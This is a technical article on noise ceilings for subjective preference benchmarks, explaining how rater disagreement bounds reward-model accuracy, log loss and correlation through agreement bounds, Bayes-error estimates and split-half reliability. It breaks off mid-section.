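# Noise Ceilings for Subjective Preference Benchmarks and the Meaning of Flat Scaling Curves

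## Preference benchmarks, reward models and rater disagreement

A preference benchmark measures how well a model predicts which of two things people will prefer, such as two chatbot answers, images, graphic designs or research proposals. It contains many pairs, each labelled with what one or more people chose. The models tested are usually reward models, which learn from human comparisons to give outputs scores that predict which one people prefer. Chatbot developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to give answers with high scores.

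People often disagree about which item in a pair is better. Suppose a reward model gets 70% of a benchmark's pairs right, and a model ten times as large, with more training data, also gets 70%. There may be nothing more to predict in the labels, because on a typical pair three people in ten would have chosen the other item. Or both models may have missed regularities that a better model would find. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know the noise ceiling, which is the best expected score any predictor can reach on the benchmark, given its labels and the information the predictor sees. If the ceiling is 71%, the larger model had almost no room to improve, but if it is 85%, the ceiling doesn't explain why the larger model did no better.

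In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, one answer written with access to stored facts about them and one without. On pairs where the participant had called one answer "much better", a reward model predicted 72.8% of the choices of people whose votes it had not trained on. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later with their earlier choices hidden. On the "much better" pairs, they took the same side 34 times out of 46, or 73.9%. The model may still have room to improve, even though these two percentages are close. With only 46 repeats, the second has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points either way. A person's agreement with their own earlier choice is also not a ceiling on a predictor's accuracy. Someone who would pick answer A on 80% of occasions repeats an earlier choice only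 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a predictor that always names A is right 80% of the time.

### Building a preference benchmark

The simplest design has a prompt, two outputs and one vote. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took their pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. They drew 50,000 of these comparisons so that 20 chosen models appeared equally often, removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and kept 16,038 pairs. The votes came from 6,120 people, fewer than three each on average. Each pair has only the vote of the visitor who wrote the prompt, so nobody can tell from the data whether a second person would have agreed.

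Other datasets collect several votes per pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two of them. In MultiPref, four raters compare each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two answers' scores serves as the preference. *TASTE* (2026) is a collection of AI-generated graphic designs rated by professional designers (hereafter the designer dataset). It has five votes per pair and takes the majority vote as the answer a model should predict.

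Benchmark builders also decide which pairs to leave out, and these choices move the ceiling. Frick and colleagues exclude ties from their accuracy score. The original release of HelpSteer2 omitted examples on which raters disagreed strongly, and Zhang and colleagues put them back because they wanted to study disagreement. The memory study collected 821 usable judgments but tested its reward model only on the 291 that showed a clear preference. Removing contested pairs leaves those on which people agree or hold firm views, so the best attainable score rises even though no rater has become more consistent.

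### Training and scoring a reward model

A typical reward model is a language model with a small extra component that turns its internal representation of a prompt and an answer into one number, the reward r. To connect rewards with votes, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For answers A and B to the same prompt:

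P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, that chance is 0.73, and if the rewards are equal, it is 0.5. The prediction is an estimate of the pair's vote probability, p, which is the chance that a rater drawn at random from the population prefers the first item, here A.

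Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out the assumptions behind the formula. Each answer has a fixed underlying quality, and each rater adds a personal bias to it and always picks the answer with the higher total. The vote is random only because the rater is chosen at random. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) instead assumes that each rater has their own utility for each answer, that random noise disturbs each judgment, and that developers fit a single reward model to the pooled votes. Both accounts produce a formula of the same shape, so a vote probability of 0.7 may mean that 70% of people firmly prefer A, or that everyone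 leans towards A but wavers. One vote per pair is not enough to tell which.

Reward-modelling data are also sparse, because an answer usually appears in only one comparison. Chatbot Arena, as Sun and colleagues point out, has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, over 26,000 for each, so a simple record of wins and losses is very informative. A reward model instead has to infer quality from features of the text, and it can fail at this for reasons unrelated to rater noise, such as too few examples or a representation that lacks the relevant feature.

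Reward models are commonly scored by pairwise accuracy or log loss. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher reward to the item labelled as preferred. Log loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, so lower is better. If a model gave one answer a probability of 0.73, its loss on that pair is 0.31 if the rater picked that answer and 1.31 if the rater picked the other. A model that always gives both answers a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. Training normally minimises log loss, but published comparisons tend to report accuracy.

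Accuracy does not measure a model's confidence. If two models are each right on 70% of pairs, but the first always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.70 and the second always gives 0.99, their log losses are 0.61 and 1.39. Real reward models show this kind of overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues ran a 27-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series on MultiPref, and it gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.84 where raters agreed on a winner and 0.76 where most raters had called the pair a tie.

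### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreement is accidental, as when raters lose concentration, misread an answer or misunderstand the instructions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of chatbot answers with human scores on a 100-point scale, for cases where one person had scored the same exchange more than once. One answer merely repeated the prompt word for word, and the same rater gave it 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. Since 1 is a sensible score for a broken answer, the 47 was probably the result of careless reading.

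A careful rater can also answer differently on another day. Another person in PRISM saw the prompt "Hello" with a routine greeting in reply, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues think that people have no real preference about such content and give a number because the task requires one. They chose these examples because the scores clashed, so the examples do not show how common the problem is. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites work in which raters contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Changes over time need not be random, either. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater scored a set of images again after six months and agreed only moderately with the earlier scores (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where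 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The study attributes the inconsistencies to a change in the rater's sensitivity to errors of representation, and suggests that the rater had become more critical with practice.

Differences of taste between people are more durable. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is 356 words long and lists factors to consider, while the other is 53 words long. Neither is wrong, and a person who likes brevity will probably choose the short one again next week. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs on which opinions were only slight. In a sample they read to find the causes, length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and formatting in 20% and 32%; a case could have several causes. They conclude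 that individual preferences explain most of the disagreement and rater errors only a minority. They inferred the causes from the pairs, without explanations from the raters.

Finally, the two items may be almost equally good. In a forced choice, p is then near 0.5 however attentive the raters are. In the memory study, participants who had first called an answer "slightly better" chose the same side three days later in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), well below the rate for "much better". *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read the answers they were comparing. It found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the two at least twice, and interprets this as a sign of indecision.

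A three-to-two vote looks the same whichever of these causes produced it. Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic variation, which has structure a model can learn, from random variation, which has none. Stable taste is systematic, but a slip is mostly random, and better instructions or an attention check might have prevented it. Researchers need repeated votes and rater identities to estimate how much each source contributes, and most large preference datasets lack one or both.

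### Where the idea came from

Psychologists faced this problem first. According to a commentary by the PMC Lab, Charles Spearman's 1904 paper on measuring association set out correlation, reliability and the correction for unreliability. These ideas treat an observed test score as a true score plus error. Error weakens every correlation involving the test, so two tests of closely related abilities may correlate weakly because they measure those abilities poorly. For ratings, reliability is the share of variance in the averaged ratings that would recur with a new set of raters.

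Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they began testing models that predict brain activity. If a person in a scanner sees the same picture twice, the two recordings differ because attention wanders, breathing changes and the equipment adds noise. A model given only the picture cannot predict those differences. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, a 2015 brain-imaging study, states that imperfect predictions may come from a flawed model, measurement noise, or both, which is nearly the same puzzle that reward models present.

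Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) trace the history of corrections for noise in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*. In 2002 Sahani and Linden introduced a measure of how much of the stimulus-driven part of a neural response a model captures, and in 2004 Hsu and colleagues divided a model's correlation by an estimate of the highest correlation possible. The term "noise ceiling" was in use by 2014, when *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* defined it as the correlation expected from the unknown true model, given the noise in the data. The paper recommended looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and improving the experiment if the best model reaches a ceiling far below 1. In *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) added that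 the usual ceiling reflects only noise in the test data and assumes unlimited training data. This matters for scaling because a model with a finite training set may stall below the ceiling for lack of examples.

Machine-learning researchers adopted noise ceilings when comparing the internal activity of artificial networks with brain recordings, and they now apply them to human labels as well. Applying them to preferences changes what "noise" means, because a dissenting vote, unlike scanner noise, may reflect a considered opinion. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) use the word only for unwanted variation that hides a true label, and count disagreement rooted in beliefs and experience as signal. But any variation the predictor has no way to anticipate lowers the noise ceiling, even if it comes from sincere differences of taste.

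### Relative to which target, and to what information

A benchmark's ceiling is therefore undefined until someone specifies what the model should predict. If a random rater has a 0.7 probability of preferring one item in a pair, a model that picks that item will match one random rater's vote 70% of the time. It will match the majority vote of five random raters about 84% of the time, because a majority is less likely than a single rater to favour the less popular item. If the target is the population average, the model has to output 0.7, and a perfect model can do so exactly. Maier and colleagues make a similar distinction for brain data, with one ceiling for single recordings and another for averaged ones.

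Who is on the panel matters as well as how many raters it has. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least self-consistent raters from PluriHarms, a dataset of human ratings of how harmful prompts are, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts. Those raters were also more lenient, so removing them shifted the ratings toward greater harm as well as making them more consistent.

The other part of the specification is the model's input. Suppose half of all raters always want the shorter answer and half always want the longer one. A model given only the pair of answers cannot beat 50% accuracy, but a model also given the rater's identity could be right every time. The memory study gives its reward model some information about the user by including their stored memories with the question and answers.

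In *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*, Snoek, Jack and colleagues (2023) asked Western and East Asian participants to name the emotion in animated faces, and tested how well seven models predicted their answers from the facial movements alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.68 and the noise ceiling was 0.88. Better models of facial movement could close the gap between the two. The ceiling is below 1 because different people see different emotions in the same movements, so only a model with information about the viewer could score above 0.88. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) limits its own bound in the same way, to models that receive the same kind of input and predict the labels of the same population of raters.

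## How rater disagreement limits the best possible score

Once a benchmark's builders have fixed the target and the model's input, the vote probabilities determine the noise ceiling. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption that a vote on a pair is like the toss of a weighted coin, with probability p of favouring the first item. A model that sees only the pair can at best learn p, not the outcome of each vote.

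### Single votes

A model that names the more popular item in a pair matches a random rater's vote with a probability equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. Switching between the two items only lowers that probability, so no strategy does better. Its average over the benchmark's pairs is the single-label ceiling:

C = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

Here E stands for the average over pairs. In a toy benchmark where p is 0.95 on 40% of pairs, 0.75 on 30% and 0.5 on the remaining 30%, the ceiling is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.755. Even a perfect model falls 24.5 percentage points short of 100%, and 15 of those points come from the evenly split pairs. Removing those pairs would raise the ceiling to 0.86 with the same raters.

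C is an expected score, so a perfect model can score above or below it by chance. On 500 pairs drawn from the toy benchmark, its score would differ from the expected 75.5% by more than about two percentage points roughly a third of the time.

Noise in the test votes sets the ceiling. Noise in the training votes does not cap accuracy in the same way, because a model can learn which item is more popular from many similar pairs. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues treated a strong reward model's probabilities as the true vote probabilities, then trained small language models either on those probabilities or on one simulated vote per pair. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, a one-billion-parameter Llama model reached 93.8% accuracy after training on the probabilities and 93.3% after training on the votes. On a different benchmark the gap was wider (81.9% against 76.7%), so training on noisy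 votes made the models generalise less well.

### Majority votes and log loss

The ceiling is higher when the label is the majority vote of a panel. If m is the larger of p and 1 − p, and the panel has an odd number n of raters, the chance that most of them choose the more popular item follows from the binomial distribution:

M(m) = Σ (n choose k) mᵏ (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

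With m = 0.75 and five raters, the chances of five, four and three votes for the popular item are 0.24, 0.40 and 0.26, which add up to 0.90. The majority-label ceiling is the average of M(m) over pairs. In the toy benchmark, it is 0.80 for three raters and 0.82 for five. Adding more raters can never raise it above 0.85, because the majority on an evenly split pair is still equally likely to go either way. This kind of ceiling applies to accuracy on the designer dataset.

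Log loss has a floor instead of a ceiling. If a model gives the first item a probability of r, its expected loss on the pair is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). This is smallest when r = p, and its value there is the entropy of the vote:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The log-loss floor is the average of H(p) over pairs, which is 0.456 nats (units of entropy based on the natural logarithm) in the toy benchmark. An overconfident model can reach the accuracy ceiling without reaching this floor. On a pair with p = 0.75, a model that gives the popular item a probability of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.65, compared with a minimum of 0.56.

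Liu and colleagues prove that the expected loss depends only on the average label, so replacing each vote with the share of a panel that chose the first item doesn't change the floor. Using the panel's majority vote instead lowers the floor, because the majority is more predictable than a single vote. With five raters, the toy benchmark's floor would fall from 0.456 to 0.31, so log losses measured against majority labels aren't comparable with those measured against individual votes.

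A log-loss floor also doesn't translate into a single accuracy ceiling. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* notes that when there are two options, an item's entropy fixes its lowest possible error exactly. But the same average entropy can come from different mixtures of pairs. A floor of 0.456 is compatible with a single-label ceiling of 0.67 if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, or of 0.83 if every pair has the same 83–17 split.

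### Bounds from pairwise agreement

Nobody observes p directly. What researchers often report is pairwise agreement, the chance that two random raters give the same answer. Both choose the first item with probability p², and both choose the second with probability (1 − p)², so

A = E[p² + (1 − p)²]

In the toy benchmark, A is 0.70, more than five percentage points below the ceiling. The gap arises because a second rater sometimes picks the less popular item, while a model can always pick the more popular one. The same reason explains the gap when one person repeats a comparison.

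| Pairs in the toy benchmark | Two raters agree | Best accuracy on one vote | Best accuracy on a five-rater majority | Lowest log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% with p = 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.199 |
| 30% with p = 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.896 | 0.562 |
| 30% with p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| All pairs | 0.70 | 0.755 | 0.82 | 0.456 |

Agreement does not determine the ceiling, but it confines it to a range. Let q = |2p − 1| measure how lopsided the vote on a pair is, from 0 when raters are evenly split to 1 when they are unanimous. The larger of p and 1 − p equals (1 + q)/2, and p² + (1 − p)² equals (1 + q²)/2. Therefore

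C = (1 + E[q])/2

A = (1 + E[q²])/2

Since q lies between 0 and 1, q² is never larger than q, and so A cannot exceed C. In the other direction, the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so E[q] is at most √E[q²], which is √(2A − 1). Together these give

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

If A is 0.73, the ceiling lies between 0.73 and 0.84. It is 0.73 if raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, because then a second rater does as well as a perfect model. It is 0.84 if raters split 84% to 16% on every pair. Real benchmarks mix clear and contested pairs, so their ceilings fall between these extremes. In the toy benchmark, the formula gives a range of 0.70 to 0.82, and the true ceiling is 0.755. The range is widest, at 12.5 percentage points, when A is 0.625.

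Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved an equivalent inequality in 1967 while studying the nearest-neighbour rule, a classifier that gives a new item the label of the most similar item in its training data. With unlimited data, the most similar item is practically identical to the new one, so its label is like a second rater's vote on the same item. The rule's error rate is therefore the rate at which two raters disagree, 1 − A, while the best possible classifier's error rate is 1 − C. Devroye's *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981) gives a short proof that the nearest-neighbour error rate is at most 2(1 − C)C, without the continuity conditions that Cover and Hart needed. Rearranging this inequality gives the upper bound on C above. It also implies that the lowest possible error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. If raters disagree on 27%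 of pairs, every model will get at least 13.5% of votes wrong on average.

These bounds can be calculated from only two votes per pair. A third vote makes the estimate of A more precise but does not narrow the range between the bounds, because the chance that all three raters agree is 1 − 3p(1 − p), which depends on the same quantity, p(1 − p), as the chance that two agree. A fourth vote gives information about how lopsidedness varies between pairs. In the toy benchmark, knowing how often four raters are unanimous would raise the lower bound from 0.70 to 0.74.

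The bounds also assume that researchers measure agreement among people from the same population as the voters whose choices the model must predict. If researchers recruited two outside raters to compare answers from Chatbot Arena, those raters might agree with each other more or less often than the site's own voters would, and the bounds would not strictly apply.

Many researchers have nevertheless used agreement as an upper limit. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. For Albanian and Spanish, its classifier performed barely above chance but very close to the agreement between annotators. Under that hypothesis, the classifier had little left to learn, but the comparison cannot establish this because two annotators may agree with each other less often than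 a good model agrees with either of them. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* cites simulations published by Richie and colleagues in 2022, which also led to the conclusion that agreement between annotators is not an upper bound on model performance.

### Models that pass human agreement

A model that scores above A may look as if it had seen the test labels. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) report such a score for a reward model that judges music. They had 31 annotators compare clips from 23 music generators and choose which was better as music and which followed the instructions better. Three annotators then labelled the 500 test pairs again. The new labels matched the old ones 75.2% of the time on musical quality and 75.0% on following instructions. The team's best reward model matched the original labels 78.2% of the time on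 musical quality and about 74% on following instructions.

Ma and colleagues considered whether these scores were unrealistically high. They concluded that scores near the level of human agreement support the benchmark's validity and do not suggest overfitting to noisy labels. The bounds are a better reason not to suspect overfitting. With agreement of 75.2%, the ceiling lies between 75% and 85%, so a model can reach 78.2% without having seen the answers. But if the ceiling is near 85%, the model could still gain almost seven percentage points.

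The 75.2% gives a valid range whether each new label came from one annotator or from several pooled together. A pooled label matches the original votes at least as often as a single new vote does, and no label can match them more often than C on average.

Sampling error widens the range. The 95% confidence interval on the agreement runs from 71.1% to 78.7%, which allows a ceiling anywhere from 0.71 to 0.88. The model's score also has a margin of error of more than three percentage points, so its lead over human agreement could be due to chance. Agreement also depends on the choice of annotators and pairs. It was lower on training pairs that two or more annotators had labelled, at 72.4% on musical quality and 69.1% on instructions.

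In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026), an automatic judge and four annotators each rated 168 images on a three-point scale for how well they showed a described subject. Two annotators gave the same rating 57.6% of the time on average, while the judge matched the annotators' majority rating 67.9% of the time. Measured by weighted kappa, the judge also agreed with the majority (0.729) more than any two annotators agreed with each other.

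The lower bound still holds with three options, but the formula for the upper bound has to change. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, two raters agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + p₃². This is a weighted average of the three probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is the accuracy of a model that always names the most popular option. Much of the judge's advantage here also comes from comparing it with a majority of four people, which is less erratic than one person and so easier to match. In the fairer comparison with one annotator at a time, the judge did about as well as another human, with a kappa between 0.532 and 0.581, compared with an average of 0.531 for two annotators.

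A judge that agrees well with the majority overall can still systematically favour one kind of output. In a second test, Xu and colleagues had two annotators and the judge rate images for 40 new prompts. The image generator had received either a short correct description of the subject or its own longer chain of reasoning. On average, the judge rated the images from the short descriptions 0.38 points higher, while the annotators rated them 0.03 points higher, with a standard error of 0.11.

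A model can also score above the human agreement rate when its test labels come from a narrower group than the people whose agreement researchers measured. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) examined models that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. The researchers had previously discussed how rater disagreement might limit such models, but found that this ceiling did not apply to TUAB, a dataset labelled by a single team. A model can learn to replicate one team's judgement even where other experts would disagree. If the team is consistent, its vote probabilities are near 0 or 1, so the ceiling for predicting its labels is close to 1. On AutoTUAB, a second dataset with labels from a more varied set of raters, the models came close to the top of the 82–88% range of agreement that earlier studies had reported. The researchers expected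 the ceiling there to be similar to human agreement or slightly higher.

### The claimed 70% ceiling on subjective tasks

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested seven reward models on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), keeping only creative and everyday prompts that did not call for technical accuracy. The models scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness, but between 60.0% and 68.7% on the subjective votes. Jia and colleagues conclude that even the best model cannot surpass "the 70% accuracy ceiling on subjective tasks". They connect this with a finding that human agreement is capped at 70–80%, citing the papers that introduced the preference datasets HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback.

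The agreement figures do not support a ceiling of 70%. If two raters agree 70% of the time, the ceiling is between 70% and 82%, and if they agree 80% of the time, it is between 80% and 89%. A ceiling of exactly 70% would require agreement to be at the bottom of the quoted range and every pair to be either unanimous or evenly split. Jia and colleagues describe preferences on subjective tasks as following an approximate 70:30 ratio. If 70% of people took the same side on every pair, the ceiling would be 70%, but two people would then agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), far less than the 70–80% cited to explain the ceiling.

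The agreement figures also come from other datasets, with different prompts, answers and raters. LMArena has only one vote per conversation, so it gives no estimate of A. Jia and colleagues had two annotators review 50 of the conversations, but the annotators judged whether the answers were acceptable. They found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of cases. Even when both answers are acceptable, most people might prefer the same one.

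The remaining evidence comes from seven reward models with up to eight billion parameters, the best of which scored 68.7%. A model's expected score can't exceed the ceiling, so this is evidence that the ceiling on these votes is about 69% or higher, but it doesn't show how much higher. The ceiling could be 70%, or it could be 80%, which would leave the best model more than ten points short.

Jia and colleagues also trained models that receive a written criterion, such as a preference for concise replies, along with the two answers. With criteria that fitted the original votes, their four-billion-parameter model chose correctly about 97% of the time. But these criteria revealed much about which answer to choose. GPT-4o had read both answers and written one set of reasons someone might prefer the first and another set for the second, and the model received the set written for the answer it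 was supposed to choose. The high score shows that a model can apply a stated criterion. It doesn't show that a model can predict votes equally well without being told the voter's reasons, a task with a lower ceiling.

### Estimating the lowest error from soft labels

When a dataset has many votes per item, researchers can estimate the ceiling directly instead of bounding it. The lowest error rate any classifier can reach is called the Bayes error. For single votes it is 1 − C, the average of the smaller of p and 1 − p. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) propose estimating it with this average, using a "soft label" between 0 and 1 in place of each item's p. The method needs neither a trained model nor the items themselves. If the soft labels equal the true probabilities, the estimate is correct on average, and with 500 items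 it falls within about three percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

Ishida and colleagues suggest using the estimate to tell whether a classifier can still improve and to detect overfitting to a test set, since no model should have an error rate below the Bayes error. They found that a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, had reached or was about to reach the estimated limit on two image benchmarks. They also applied the method to a machine-learning conference's accept or reject decisions, which are much closer to preference than to object recognition.

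The main difficulty is that nobody knows the true probabilities. Estimating them from the share of raters who chose each option makes the ceiling too high when there are few raters, because small samples make people look more decided than they are. Five votes on an evenly split pair, for example, always produce a majority of at least 60%. Ishida and colleagues show that this bias disappears if the more popular option for each item is also known. The Bayes error can then be estimated as the share of votes against that option, even with only one vote per item. For preference pairs, though, the more popular option is what the reward model is meant to predict. If researchers use a model's own choices instead, the calculation gives that model's error rate, which doesn't show how much a better model could gain.

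*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that estimates of the Bayes error from vote shares are never too high on average, provided the votes come from the same distribution as the test labels. It also shows that extra votes reduce the bias much faster on lopsided items than on evenly split ones. In an image test with about 50 votes per item, the paper's bound on the bias was less than 0.3 percentage points, compared with more than 55 under earlier theory. The bias shrinks more slowly for contested preference pairs, because many of their vote probabilities are near 0.5.

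The condition about matching distributions can fail badly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the Vision Transformer's error rate was lower than the Bayes error estimated from about 50 human votes per image, which should be impossible. Ushio and colleagues trace this to how people labeled the images. The original labels came from a search for images of each category, before the pictures were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The later voters saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure what they showed. Their votes therefore measured a harder task than the one the classifier was scored on. A similar mismatch would arise if users supplied a preference benchmark's test labels and hired raters supplied the votes for its ceiling.

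Using a reward model's predicted probabilities as the soft labels is also unreliable, and Ushio and colleagues show that perfect calibration does not fix this. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.7 turn out right. If the order of the two items in each pair is random, a model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities would give a ceiling of 0.5 whatever people prefer. The same problem affects better models, because any calibrated model's accuracy equals its average confidence in its choices. Putting its probabilities into the formula for C therefore returns its own accuracy, so the model would appear to have reached the ceiling.

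Ushio and colleagues find a weaker condition under which imperfect soft labels work. The labels may be too confident or too cautious, as long as they rank the items correctly from lowest true probability to highest. Isotonic calibration then fits a rising step function that converts the labels into probabilities, using one observed vote per item. With enough items, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error. For preferences, an overconfident reward model could therefore supply the soft labels, but only if it ranked all pairs correctly by p. A model that doesn't capture something people care about will usually put some pairs in the wrong order, and the estimated ceiling can then be too low.

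*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* shows how widely such estimates can vary on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled with emotions by an average of 3.4 people each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, different ways of correcting for the small number of votes put the lowest possible error between 25.8% and 39.1%. Across all the paper's estimates, the share of a classifier's error that no model could remove ranged from 38% to 103%. The top of that range is impossible because it puts the classifier's error below the lowest possible error. After also allowing for careless labelling, the paper concludes only that at least about a third of the classifier's error was irreducible.

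## Ceilings from split halves and reliability

Many benchmarks collect ratings on a scale instead of choices between two items. The target is then each item's average rating, and researchers usually score a model by the Pearson correlation between its predictions and those averages. The correlation is 1 if the predictions and averages lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation. It doesn't change if the predictions are all too high by the same amount or too spread out by the same factor.

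An average over a few raters is partly accidental, because a different panel would have produced a different one. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) defines the ceiling as the highest correlation that any function of the item can reach. It proves that the best function is the item's expected rating, which is the average that an unlimited number of raters would give. The ceiling is therefore

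ceiling = √(variance of expected ratings / variance of observed averages)

The fraction under the square root is the reliability of the averages. Nobody observes the expected ratings, so researchers estimate reliability from how closely two groups of raters agree.

### The split-half method

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used this method on a set of AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. They dropped illustrations and other images that were not meant to look real, which left 1,367. The calculation has six steps:

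1. Divide the raters at random into two groups, here of 12 and 13.
2. Average the ratings of each image within each group.
3. Correlate the two lists of averages across images. The result, r, was 0.50.
4. Apply the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), to get the reliability of the full panel's averages, 0.67.
5. Take the square root to get the ceiling, 0.82.
6. Repeat over many random splits and average. Re Depaolini and Hasson used 20.

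The Spearman–Brown formula corrects the correlation between two halves of a panel for the smaller number of raters in each half. Let V be the variance of the expected ratings and E the variance that noise adds to the full panel's averages. Averages from half as many raters have twice the noise variance, so the two halves correlate at r = V/(V + 2E). The reliability of the full panel is V/(V + E), which equals 2r/(1 + r). Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula in 1910, in work on the reliability of mental tests.

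A single split can give an estimate that is too high or too low by chance. In simulations of reaction-time tasks, *Reaction time task reliability is more accurately computed* found that combining many random splits was much more accurate than a common shortcut, which groups the trials into sets and computes Cronbach's alpha, another reliability statistic. Researchers disagree about when to average across splits. Re Depaolini and Hasson average the correlations before correcting them, *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* averages the final ceilings, and Maier and colleagues recommend averaging after the Spearman–Brown step but before the square root. The order matters little if the splits give similar results.

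The method is unreliable when the halves barely correlate. A negative r puts a negative number under the square root, and researchers usually replace it with zero. Maier and colleagues show that this raises the average estimate, because it removes values that are low by chance but keeps those that are high by chance. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* describes a method its author learned in a laboratory that applied it to recordings from neurons, typically with hundreds of images and about 50 repetitions of each. Preference datasets with three to five raters per item give much noisier estimates unless they contain many items.

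### Why the square root is needed

The average ratings from two panels of the same size are both noisy. Their covariance is V and each has a variance of V + E, so they correlate at V/(V + E), which is the reliability R. A perfect model predicts the expected ratings without noise, so when it is compared with a panel, only the panel's averages are noisy, and the correlation is √R. In the authenticity data, a second panel of 25 people would correlate with the first at about 0.67, while a perfect model would correlate with the first at 0.82. Pairwise agreement is also lower than the single-label ceiling because both labels in a pair are noisy.

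R is also the ceiling for explained variance, which is the square of the correlation. A perfect model explains a share R of the variance in the panel's averages. Researchers should therefore compare explained variance with 0.67 and correlations with 0.82.

Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025), in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, warn that researchers often mistake split-half reliability for a limit on correlation because it comes from a correlation coefficient. This makes the ceiling too low, so models seem closer to the true ceiling than they are. In a systematic review of the literature, van Bree and colleagues found that this mistaken reading was the most common.

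The error can change the conclusion. Re Depaolini and Hasson's best image models correlated with the authenticity ratings at about 0.63. That is 94% of 0.67, which would suggest the models had almost no room to improve, but only 77% of the true ceiling. Averaging the predictions of 60 trained models raised the correlation to 0.73, which would be impossible if 0.67 were the limit.

Even with the right ceiling, a model's closeness to it can be reported as a fraction of the ceiling correlation or as a fraction of the explainable variance. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tested how well signals available before training predict which mathematics problems a language model will improve on. Duan treated separate training runs like raters and estimated the ceiling from how well they agreed. For one base model, the best signal had a correlation of 0.52 and the ceiling was 0.95. The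 signal therefore reached 55% of the ceiling but explained only 30% of the explainable variance (0.52²/0.95²).

### A prediction that beats half the respondents

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to play the 1,271 people who had answered a 2025 survey of Baltimore residents. For each person, the model received a demographic profile and answers to 258 questions, then answered 22 questions new to the 2026 survey. Bafna and colleagues registered the predictions before the new survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results.

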